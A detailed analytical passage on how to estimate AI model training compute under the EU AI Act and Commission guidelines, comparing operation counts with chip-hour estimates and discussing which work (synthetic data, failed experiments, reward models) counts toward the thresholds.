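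Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. A final stage used about 800 billion tokens and increased the sequence length in six steps from 8,192 to about 131,000 tokens. The estimates below assume that those 800 billion tokens are included in the 15.6 trillion and that the whole stage used the maximum sequence length, which slightly overstates the compute.

| Counting method | FLOP per token, 8,192-token sequences | FLOP per token, 131,072-token sequences | Total FLOP |
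|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 2.43 × 10^12 | 2.43 × 10^12 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Adding attention to earlier tokens only | 2.53 × 10^12 | 4.05 × 10^12 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Adding attention between all pairs (PaLM) | 2.63 × 10^12 | 5.68 × 10^12 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the shortcut. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, which matches the count that includes attention only to earlier tokens. They put the difference from the shortcut at about 6% and recommend the shortcut in most cases. With the PaLM formula, the difference is 15%. Meta's description could also mean that the 800 billion tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. In that case, the count with attention only to earlier tokens would be 4.3 × 10^25.

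The choice of method doesn't matter legally for Llama 3.1 405B, which is at about four times the European threshold under all of them. It would matter for a model of the same shape trained on a quarter of the data, with the same share of long sequences. The shortcut would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Adding attention to earlier tokens would give 1.02 × 10^25, and the PaLM formula would give 1.09 × 10^25, both above it.

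The Commission's guidelines call for the number of operations performed, which could depend on the software, so they don't settle which count is right. Some programs calculate every pair and then discard the half that the model may not use, while others skip that half. Llama 3 also blocks attention between separate documents in the same sequence. If a sequence of 8,192 tokens contains eight documents of 1,024 tokens each, the model needs only an eighth of the pairs that a single document of 8,192 tokens would require.

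Newer designs fit the formula even less well. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which estimates the cost of running several models, notes that attention in the language model GLM-5 reads only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. In a sequence of 131,072 tokens, ordinary attention would read about 65,000 on average. A lighter component still scores every pair to choose those 2,048, so including the PaLM term overestimates this model's compute, and leaving attention out underestimates it. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) has separate formulas for several such designs. Its count for ordinary attention is a sixth higher than the standard one because it includes scores that the chip recalculates in the backward pass. The Commission lets providers leave out such recomputation, but those using this formula would have to subtract it.

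### The Commission's test for a "large" model

The Commission limits its shortcut to large models. Footnote 13 of the guidelines defines these as models with far more parameters than one twelfth of their context length (the number of tokens they process at once). This condition is meant to ensure that attention uses a negligible share of the compute.

The test is far too easy to pass. For a context of 8,192 tokens, the threshold for a large model is one twelfth of that, or 683 parameters, which a model with a million parameters exceeds by a factor of about 1,500. Even for 131,072 tokens, the threshold is only about 11,000 parameters.

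The one twelfth seems to come from Kaplan and colleagues, who applied it to the model's width. In a standard design, a model has about 12 × L × width² parameters. The cost of the parameters in the forward pass is twice that, and the cost of attention to earlier tokens is 2 × L × width × T. Dividing the second by the first gives

attention cost ÷ parameter cost = T ÷ (12 × width)

so attention is negligible when the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context. The Commission appears to have replaced the width with the number of parameters, which is larger by a factor of 12 × L × width. To express the test in parameters, it would have to require that P be much larger than L × width × T.

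Llama 3.1 405B easily passes the corrected test at 8,192 tokens, where its parameter count is 24 times the product of its layer count, width and sequence length. At 131,072 tokens the ratio is only 1.5, and attention to earlier tokens adds two thirds to the compute. In small models, attention becomes significant at much shorter sequence lengths. *ForgeTrain* puts attention at 18.8% of the operations for a model with half a billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, even though it counts only attention to earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues, who trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, found that attention's share was not negligible at 2,048 tokens and stopped using the shortcut that leaves it out.

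Leaving out attention to earlier tokens matters most around the 10^23 criterion, where the models are small. Suppose a provider trains a model with 16 layers of width 2,048, about 805 million parameters, on 20 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192. The shortcut gives 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the criterion. Including attention to earlier tokens adds a third and brings the total to 1.3 × 10^23. The model meets the condition in footnote 13 by a factor of more than a million, so a provider that follows the guidelines exactly would use the shortcut and get the lower figure.

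### Images and speech

Many image models use each parameter many times per input. In a convolutional network, a small filter slides across the image and repeats its calculation at every position. A layer that applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to 64 channels (layers of image data) has about 37,000 parameters. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, it does about 3.7 billion operations in the forward pass, or 100,000 per parameter. Doubling the height and width of the image quadruples the work without adding parameters. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) measured between 149 forward-pass operations per parameter, for a translation model, and 1,111, for a family of image-recognition networks, so no single multiplier could replace the 6 for all of them.

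Providers of such models therefore need either a count for each layer or a profiler, a program that runs the model and adds up its operations. Profilers can also miscount. *Attention-Driven Training-Free Efficiency Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2024), a paper on image generators, found that the popular profiler THOP essentially ignored attention. Its count rose in proportion to the number of image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a picture, although the number of attention operations rises with the square of that number. Image generators can also combine image and text tokens in one attention step, as Alibaba's Qwen-Image does according to verl-omni's *Diffusion FLOPs / MFU*. With 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens, leaving out the text would understate attention compute by about a fifth.

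A profiler that measures only the forward pass counts a third of the training compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for studies of how models improve with scale, includes the backward pass in its formula for language models. But for models that combine images and text, it describes multiplying the forward-pass operations per example by the number of examples, so anyone using those totals for a legal estimate would have to triple them.

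The Commission estimated the compute of its own image example, Model B, from chip-hours, which avoids these problems but brings in an assumed utilisation.

Compute is easier to estimate for speech if the model is a transformer that works on audio tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses the same approximation as for text. The main difficulty is finding D, because developers tend to give the size of speech data in hours. A million hours of speech is 90 billion tokens at 25 tokens per second and 180 billion at 50 tokens per second.

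### One-bit models

Some researchers train models whose parameters can take only two values, such as +1 and −1, which greatly reduces the compute their arithmetic requires. Erben and colleagues suggest that for large models of this kind, such as BitNet, the formula could fall from 6 × N × D to as little as 0.16 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens, this would cut the estimate from 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP to 2.7 × 10^23.

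The 0.16 multiplier comes from energy use. For a 30-billion-parameter model on 7-nanometre chips, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 7.66 picojoules, compared with 0.20 for the BitNet versions. The ratio is about 38, and 6 ÷ 38 is 0.16. But a multiplication and an addition are still two operations, however little energy they use. The result also depends on the hardware and the size of the model, with BitNet's energy savings ranging from 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would put the multiplier between 0.15 and 0.68.

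The figure also conflicts with the rest of the study, in which Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations a run actually performs, equally at any precision, as the Commission does. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* likewise uses the same operation count for 4-bit training as it would for 16-bit. Erben and colleagues also describe 0.16 × N × D as an estimate for BitNet's inference (running the finished model), but the 6 they start from includes the backward pass, which only training needs.

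A provider of a one-bit model should therefore start from 6 × P × D. To argue for a lower total, it would do better to rely on the AI Act's definition than on energy. The Act counts operations "involving floating-point numbers", so multiplying a floating-point number by +1 or −1 still counts. If both numbers are integers, the operation arguably falls outside the definition, and the Commission's rule on precision doesn't clearly cover it. The total would then depend on which training steps use integers, so the provider would have to count operations step by step.

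## How far the two methods disagree

A provider that estimates a training run's compute once from the chips used and once from the model's design will usually get two different totals. The difference matters legally when the totals fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the number of models affected depends on how large the difference typically is.

### The 23-model comparison

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough detail to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and a regression between the two sets had an R² of 0.897. At the average ratio of 1.4, a model's two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 FLOP legal threshold if the lower one is between 7.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

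Erben and colleagues divide the higher estimate by the lower, so the ratio can't be less than 1. For 23 such ratios to average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, at least one must be about 2.5 or more. For example, estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP differ by a factor of 2.5.

The R² of 0.897 is weak evidence of accuracy near a threshold. R² measures how closely the points follow a fitted line relative to their overall spread. When the models' compute ranges over many orders of magnitude, that spread is so large that even big errors barely lower R². If the fit uses logarithms and the models' compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 leaves a typical deviation from the line of √(1 − 0.897) = 0.32 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.1. For a model that the line puts at 10^25 FLOP, that means a range from 4.8 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. Constant bias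 also does not affect R², so it would stay the same if every hardware-based estimate doubled.

Developers who disclose little are missing from the sample. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, found both a training duration and a number of chips for only 131 of the 897 models they counted in Epoch AI's database. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and it considers such estimates accurate only to within a factor of 31 either way. The 23 models therefore tell regulators little about several of the companies most likely to train above 10^25 FLOP.

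Utilisation is probably responsible for part of the 1.4, because Epoch AI has to assume a value when the developer hasn't published one.

### Other comparisons

An earlier, smaller comparison, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), found closer agreement. It applied both methods to a few models, found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, and concluded that they "tend to be within a factor of 2 of each other". Erben and colleagues cite this as a maximum factor of two, but the gap for at least one of their own 23 models appears to be larger.

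Morand and colleagues compared many more models, 119 in all. They divided each model's FLOP in Epoch AI's database by its chip's peak speed to get the hours training would have taken at full speed, then compared this with the reported chip-hours. They removed 19 models as anomalies because the full-speed hours were more than 100% or less than 10% of the reported hours. Some of these were fine-tuned models, for which the FLOP included the original training but the hours did not. The other 100 models fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.98, even though the reported hours were almost four times the full-speed hours.

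That ratio corresponds to an average utilisation of about 27%, just over half the 50% that the European Commission assumes in its examples. The comparison is partly circular, however, because Epoch AI derived some of the FLOP figures from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation.

A provider's own calculation shows how much closer the methods can come when it measures utilisation. Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, estimated the training compute of its EngGPT2 model to find out which of the AI Act's rules applied. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, multiplied the chip-hours of each training phase by the MFU they had observed:

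| Phase | A100-hours | MFU | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on longer texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training on curated data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The hardware-based estimate is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, so 6 × P × D gives 4.5 × 10^22. Rounding the parameter count explains some of the difference. The paper also gives the active share as 20.27% of 16 billion parameters, or 3.24 billion, which raises the second estimate to 4.9 × 10^22 and brings the two within a factor of 1.2 of each other. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because MFU is normally calculated from the operation count.

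An outsider who knew only the 250,000 chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation would have estimated 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, while the company's own figure is well below it. The company classified EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model anyway.

*BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary language models into diffusion models, compares the two methods on two existing diffusion models. One of them, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. They reported using 130,000 H800 chip-hours. The two figures match if the chips ran at 23.9% of their peak, which is plausible.

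For the other model, Fast-dLLM v2, the matching utilisation is only 6.4%. It is a block diffusion model, and the formula misses the extra copy of each text that such models process. *BYOD* therefore warns against reading such implied figures as measurements of the hardware, since a low value can mean that the chips were slow or that the formula missed some of the work.

### Model H

One of the Commission's own examples has a much larger gap. The European Commission describes Model H as a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100s with 80 GB of memory. It assumes 50% utilisation:

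370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23.)

The Commission doesn't name the model, but it is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in September 2024. The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip. It also gives the exact size, 1.23 billion parameters, and the amount of pre-training data, up to 9 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is therefore

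6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the hardware-based figure. If the 1B model saw fewer than 9 trillion tokens, the gap is even larger.

Model H has the highest compute of the Commission's eight examples when estimated from chip-hours, and the lowest when estimated from parameters and tokens. The two estimates are on opposite sides of the 10^23 criterion. The Commission's choice of 10^23 doesn't depend on this model, since six of the other seven are at or above that value.

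The table below applies the Commission's 50% assumption to five models whose chip-hours, parameters and token counts are public.

| Model | Chip-hours | Hardware-based estimate at 50% (FLOP) | 6 × P × D (FLOP) | Ratio | Utilisation at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 130,000 (H800) | 2.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 | 24% |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 (A100) | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 | 16% |
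| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 (H100) | 8.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.7 | 11% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 768 (A100) | 4.3 × 10^20 | 5.5 × 10^19 | 7.8 | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 (H100) | 6.6 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 9.9 | 5% |

Two of these models are diffusion models, two are cut-down versions of larger models, and EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model. The ratios for ordinary dense models are probably smaller.

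The assumed MFU of 50% explains only a little of the gap for Llama 3.2 1B. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, also on H100s. At 40%, the hardware-based estimate for the 1B model would be 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, still eight times the other method's estimate.

Llama 3.2 3B, from the same release, has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 24% more chip-hours. If Meta trained both on 9 trillion tokens, the additional parameters needed about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which over the additional 90,000 hours gives a utilisation of 33%, a fairly typical rate. At that rate, the 1B model's own training would have taken about 56,000 hours. The other 314,000 or so hours look like time that both models required regardless of their final size, though this is suggestive at best because it rests on only two models.

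Work on larger models could account for that compute. Meta made the small models by removing parameters from a bigger model (pruning), and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, here Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. If some of the 370,000 hours went to training a model before Meta pruned it, using the final parameter count in the formula would underestimate the compute.

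A forward pass through both large models to produce their outputs takes about 156 billion FLOP per token, 21 times as much as a full training pass through the 1B model. But the model card lists 86,000 hours for this work in a separate column, so the 370,000 hours probably don't include it. The token count covers only pre-training, so any fine-tuning would add chip-hours without adding tokens.

The model card doesn't break the hours down further, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these explains. Meta presumably can, and would need to, because the guidelines treat some of this work differently from the rest.

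### Averaging the two estimates

To deal with such differences, Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one estimate is *a* and the other is 1.4*a*, it is

√(*a* × 1.4*a*) = √1.4 × *a* ≈ 1.18*a*

The average is a factor of 1.18 above the lower estimate and 1.18 below the higher one. Erben and colleagues describe this as reducing the difference from 1.4 to about 1.18. But any two numbers in that ratio would give the same reduction, whether or not either is correct, so it isn't evidence that the average is closer to the true compute.

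When both estimates err in the same direction, their average is less accurate than the better one. If a run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimates are 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10^25, which is 31% too high, while the lower estimate is only 11% too high.

A miscount of the operations per token can easily affect both methods, because it carries over into the MFU. The two totals then match exactly even though both are wrong.

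Averaging the two estimates helps when their errors are independent and similar in size. If each is typically off by 20%, their average is typically off by 14%. But if one estimate is much more reliable, the average is less accurate than that estimate alone. For example, the average of an operation count that is typically off by 5% and a hardware-based estimate that is typically off by 30% is typically off by 15%. When the errors are independent, the average improves on the better estimate only if the other's typical error is less than about 1.7 times (√3) as large.

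Which estimate is more reliable depends on who makes it. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because it usually has to assume the utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation, partly because they work for any training technique and reveal less about a model's design. A provider that has measured its utilisation independently may have two good estimates to average, but a researcher who has guessed it should probably use only the operation count.

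For Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean of the two estimates is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This is above the 10^23 criterion, but it is about three times one estimate and a third of the other. If the gap comes from work on larger models, the provider should decide which of that work counts and add it up, because averaging the estimates would include an arbitrary part of it.

Erben and colleagues are also inconsistent about which average to use. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text but specify the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ, in the draft guidance in their annex. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean would put the model above the European threshold. They call the geometric mean the more conservative measurement, but a cautious regulator would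 use the higher of the two estimates.

Reporting both estimates is more useful than averaging them, because a large gap gives the regulator a reason to ask questions. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This is a loose test. Llama 3.2 1B would pass with a 9.9-fold gap, although a gap that large clearly needs explaining. A provider with a chip-based estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could declare an architecture-based estimate of 6 × 10^24 and also pass. They also suggest that the regulator could ask for a more detailed justification of each estimate, which would be a better response to smaller gaps.

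The Commission did not adopt either proposal. Its guidelines let providers choose one method and don't require them to report a second estimate.

### Leaving out the smallest 20%

Erben and colleagues also propose limiting the detail providers have to track by letting them leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator specifically asks for them. Providers would only have to certify that the combined share is below 20%.

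A model trained with nearly 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could then fall outside the EU AI Act's presumption, which applies only above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the provider spent 10^25 on pre-training and just under 2.5 × 10^24 on several smaller techniques. The smaller techniques make up just under 20% of the total, so the provider could leave them out and report 10^25.

Erben and colleagues got 20% by rounding up the 18% difference that remains after taking the geometric mean. They reason that anything smaller falls within the measurement error. But measurement error can make an estimate too high or too low, whereas leaving out compute always makes it lower. If the geometric mean is too low by a factor of 1.18 and the provider also leaves out 20%, a model trained with almost 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at 10^25.

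They also argue that compute thresholds work on a scale of orders of magnitude, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little. This is reasonable for sorting models into rough groups, and both figures are above 10^25. It is less convincing for a run of 1.25 × 10^25, because the AI Act attaches its duties to a single threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a twofold error could put the estimate below it.

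For many models the exclusion would change very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they note that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, which improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. If post-training used slightly less than that share, a provider could leave out the stage that most improved the model's reasoning.

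The exclusion would save little work near the threshold. To certify that the smaller techniques are below 20% of the total, a provider needs at least a rough estimate of their compute, which it could add to the total. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exclusion.

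## What counts: generated data, failed experiments and helper models

Both estimation methods measure only the computation that a provider decides to count. Developers use a lot of computation outside the main training run to generate training data with other models, run experiments that fail, test the model, and train helper models to guide it. The AI Act explains only briefly which of this belongs in the total, and the European Commission's guidelines leave several cases open.

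### Recital 111 and the Commission's general rule

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model but does not define the phrase. According to recital 111, the total includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law that give the reasons for its rules. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

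The European Commission's general rule instead counts compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It therefore depends on what the compute achieved, whereas the recital depends on what the provider intended. The two usually give the same answer, but they differ on a failed attempt to make useful synthetic data. The Commission lets the provider leave out that compute because it contributed nothing, even though it was meant to improve the model.

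They also differ on training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission requires providers to count any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, whatever its purpose, so a provider cannot exclude this training by arguing that it was not intended to enhance capabilities. Erben and colleagues also advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from other training and can itself make a model more capable.

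The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, first proposed a cut-off at the start of the large pre-training run. Its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, left out earlier activities such as research, prototypes, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings). This was simple to apply to early experiments, but less clear for experiments run during pre-training. In the final guidelines, the Commission dropped the cut-off and instead considers how the compute contributed to the model.

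The cumulative total matters only for the 10^25 threshold, because the 10^23 criterion uses a narrower count of the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. Suppose a small developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a language model and another 5 × 10^22 to generate its training data. The sum is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the model probably stays below the 10^23 criterion because only the training counts. The Commission doesn't explicitly exclude data generation from the narrower count, but it discusses synthetic data only under the cumulative total.

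It doesn't explain the difference either. The Commission may have wanted a simple test for the 10^23 criterion because many small developers have to check it. Any provider that might be near 10^25 has to use the broad total.

### Synthetic data

For synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes used to generate both kept and discarded samples, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

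Suppose a provider trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. This takes

6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13 ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Some of the training data came from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters, which wrote 3 trillion tokens. The provider kept the best trillion, which are part of the 13.3 trillion. Writing all 3 trillion took

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

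Including the discarded text, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the provider counted only the third of the text that it kept, generation would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 8.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The AI Act therefore presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities only if the compute used to generate the discarded text counts.

The provider also has to decide which forward passes "generate the data". A model that rewrites web pages has to process each page first, and processing an input token takes about as much compute as generating an output token. If the pages were as long as the rewritten versions, the generator would handle 6 trillion tokens and use 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.28 × 10^25. If a second model of the same size then grades all 3 trillion generated tokens to select the best trillion, that adds another 2.4 × 10^24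 FLOP. The guidelines don't mention grading, but the general rule probably covers it, since the selection is part of what makes the data useful.

**Data from outside suppliers.** The rule applies to private synthetic data no matter who generated it. A provider that buys 3 trillion tokens from another company may not know the size of the model that wrote them. If that model had 100 billion active parameters, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With 400 billion it would be 1.04 × 10^25, and with a trillion it would be 1.4 × 10^25. The classification depends on the generator's size, which the supplier may treat as a trade secret.

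The AI Office recognised this problem in its draft guidelines and added that a buyer may not know how many samples the supplier rejected. It allowed "reasonable estimates" if the provider documented its method. The final guidelines omit that passage, but the Commission still accepts approximations where precise information is unavailable and expects providers to document their assumptions.

**Public data.** Providers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this among the examples that the final text adds. The reason makes sense for text that a provider collects from the web, which includes both human and model writing.

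The reason for the exclusion is weak for data that the provider generated itself, since the provider knows where that data came from. But the exclusion covers public data even when the provider can recognise it as its own. The provider in the example could therefore apparently reduce its total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its synthetic data.

The Commission doesn't specify when the data has to become public, or whether the provider must also publish the 2 trillion tokens it discarded. Few companies would want to give competitors such an expensive dataset, so this may not be a common way round the threshold. But an organisation that publishes its data can have a lower compute total than a company that does the same work and keeps its data private.

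### Experiments and tests

The Commission does not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the provider discards. Erben and colleagues also exclude such work, comparing it to insights from earlier research, which contribute more to the whole field than to any one model. Without this exclusion, a provider would have to divide the compute from years of research among all the models that benefited from it.

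The rule that excludes failed experiments is hard to reconcile with the rule that counts discarded samples. Suppose the generator produced the 3 trillion tokens in the example from five sets of instructions, 600 billion from each, and the provider used only the output of the best set. If the other four sets were failed experiments, only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of generation counts and the total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If their outputs were discarded samples, all the generation counts and the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

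The Commission argues that discarded samples count because the provider needed all of them to find the best ones. The same argument applies to the five sets, since the provider needed all of them to find the best set. The cases may differ because a failed set of instructions teaches engineers what not to do, while ranking samples is a step in making the dataset. But a provider learns little from the last 500 billion tokens of a bad set that it didn't learn from the first few million, so a provider that generates far more than it needs to judge the results has a weak case for calling the work an experiment.

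Abandoned training raises a similar question. Suppose engineers have used 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training when they change a setting, and the model gets worse over the next 2 × 10^24. They go back to the copy saved before the change and finish the run with another 3 × 10^24. They have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but only 9 × 10^24 went into the finished model. Erben and colleagues ignore discarded branches, so they would count only the 9 × 10^24. The Commission doesn't mention this case, though its exclusion for lessons learnt by humans probably covers it. A provider that estimates compute from total chip-hours will get 1.1 × 10^25 unless it subtracts the abandoned part.

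The words "by humans" could also cause trouble. Software can search for good training settings automatically and pass the best ones to the main run, and an AI agent could run experiments and rewrite the training code itself. Neither case requires a person to learn anything, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply and the compute counts under the general rule. That would be an odd result, since the same search would be excluded if an engineer read the results. The problem affects more compute as developers leave more research to AI agents. The AI Office's draft avoided this problem by excluding all hyperparameter tuning before pre-training.

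Providers can also leave out "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. This usually makes little difference to the total. Running the 100-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of tests takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.25% of its training compute.

Testing is no longer purely diagnostic once its results go back into training. If a provider trains a model on red-teaming transcripts, the model's answers in them are synthetic data, and the compute that produced them should count. Erben and colleagues similarly include active learning, in which developers choose the next training data based on the model's current performance. An evaluation counts toward the total if software uses its scores to choose what the model trains on next, but not if engineers only read the results.

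### Reward models and value functions

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to give the scores. They may also train a value function, which predicts the final score from a partly written answer. The Commission calls both of these auxiliary models and lets providers leave out the compute used to train them.

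It gives no reason for this exclusion. One argument for it comes from Erben and colleagues, who consider it exceptionally difficult to work out how much an auxiliary model's compute improves the main model. The compute involved can also be small. Training a 100-billion-parameter reward model on a million pairs of 1,000-token answers takes only 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. But a reward model usually starts out as a pre-trained language model, whose pre-training may have used thousands of times more compute.

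The exclusion covers only the training of auxiliary models. Running a reward model to score answers contributes to the main model's capabilities, so that compute should count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues take the same view of running a helper model that is no longer being trained.

The Commission's rules conflict when the helper is part of the model itself. Some developers build the value function as an extra output of the main model, so training it also changes the main model's parameters. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, even when the auxiliary model "coincides with the concerned model", but it also requires providers to count any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Counting this compute is probably safer, since the Commission says that providers "need not" include excluded compute, which does not forbid counting it.

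### The test that Erben and colleagues propose

Erben and colleagues try to replace lists like the Commission's with a test that also works for new training techniques. For any computation, a provider would ask two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the current state of the model?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts; otherwise it doesn't. The second question separates work that is useful only for training this model from work that another developer could reuse. Erben and colleagues put reusable synthetic data in the same category as ordinary datasets, whose production nobody counts.

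One test case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched many possible continuations, and the results became its training data. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move took about 10^11. Generating the data therefore used about 540 times as much compute as learning from it.

Erben and colleagues count the search because the board positions depended on how well the program was playing at the time. They argue that the positions would be much less useful for training a different model. This is uncertain, because earlier Go programs learned from games between human experts, which means one player's games can evidently help train another. How reusable data is seems to be a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no test needs a cutoff.

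AlphaGo Zero also shows how much a compute total can depend on the word "directly". Erben and colleagues describe the search as directly contributing to parameter updates, the phrase the Commission uses to define its narrower total for the 10^23 criterion. If the Commission took the phrase to cover only the training step, its figure for a program like AlphaGo Zero would be about 540 times lower. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go, but a language model could learn in a similar way.

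The second case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used a technique called direct preference optimisation, which works roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect answers to a set of prompts, some from other models and some from the model they are training.
2. Another capable model grades the answers, and the developers pair better answers with worse ones.
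3. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to give each answer.
4. Training makes the better answer in each pair more likely, relative to the frozen copy's figures.

Erben and colleagues exclude the first two steps because other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and grades. They include the frozen copy's calculations, which are useful only for this model, and the training itself. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the frozen copy and 6 for the training, the 405-billion-parameter model needed

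8 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

for 150 million tokens. The original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 80,000 times as much, so including or excluding this stage makes no practical difference to the total. It raised the model's average score across a set of evaluations from 58.2 to 61.2.

The two cases are hard to reconcile. In the first step, the model being trained wrote some of the answers, so those answers depended on its current state, as AlphaGo Zero's positions did. Yet Erben and colleagues count the positions but not the answers. They could reply that AlphaGo Zero kept generating new data as it improved, while Tülu's developers generated theirs once, before this stage of training began. But repetition isn't part of their second question.

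The inconsistency is harmless at Tülu's scale, but for a provider that spends 10^24 FLOP having its model write its own training examples, it could determine whether the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission's rule is easier to apply here because it counts the compute used to generate the answers unless they are public, regardless of which model wrote them.

### Why the two approaches disagree on synthetic data

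The two approaches treat pre-training and most experiments the same way. They differ mainly on synthetic data, because Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable data even if the data is private. For the example above, Erben and colleagues' total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.04 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule.

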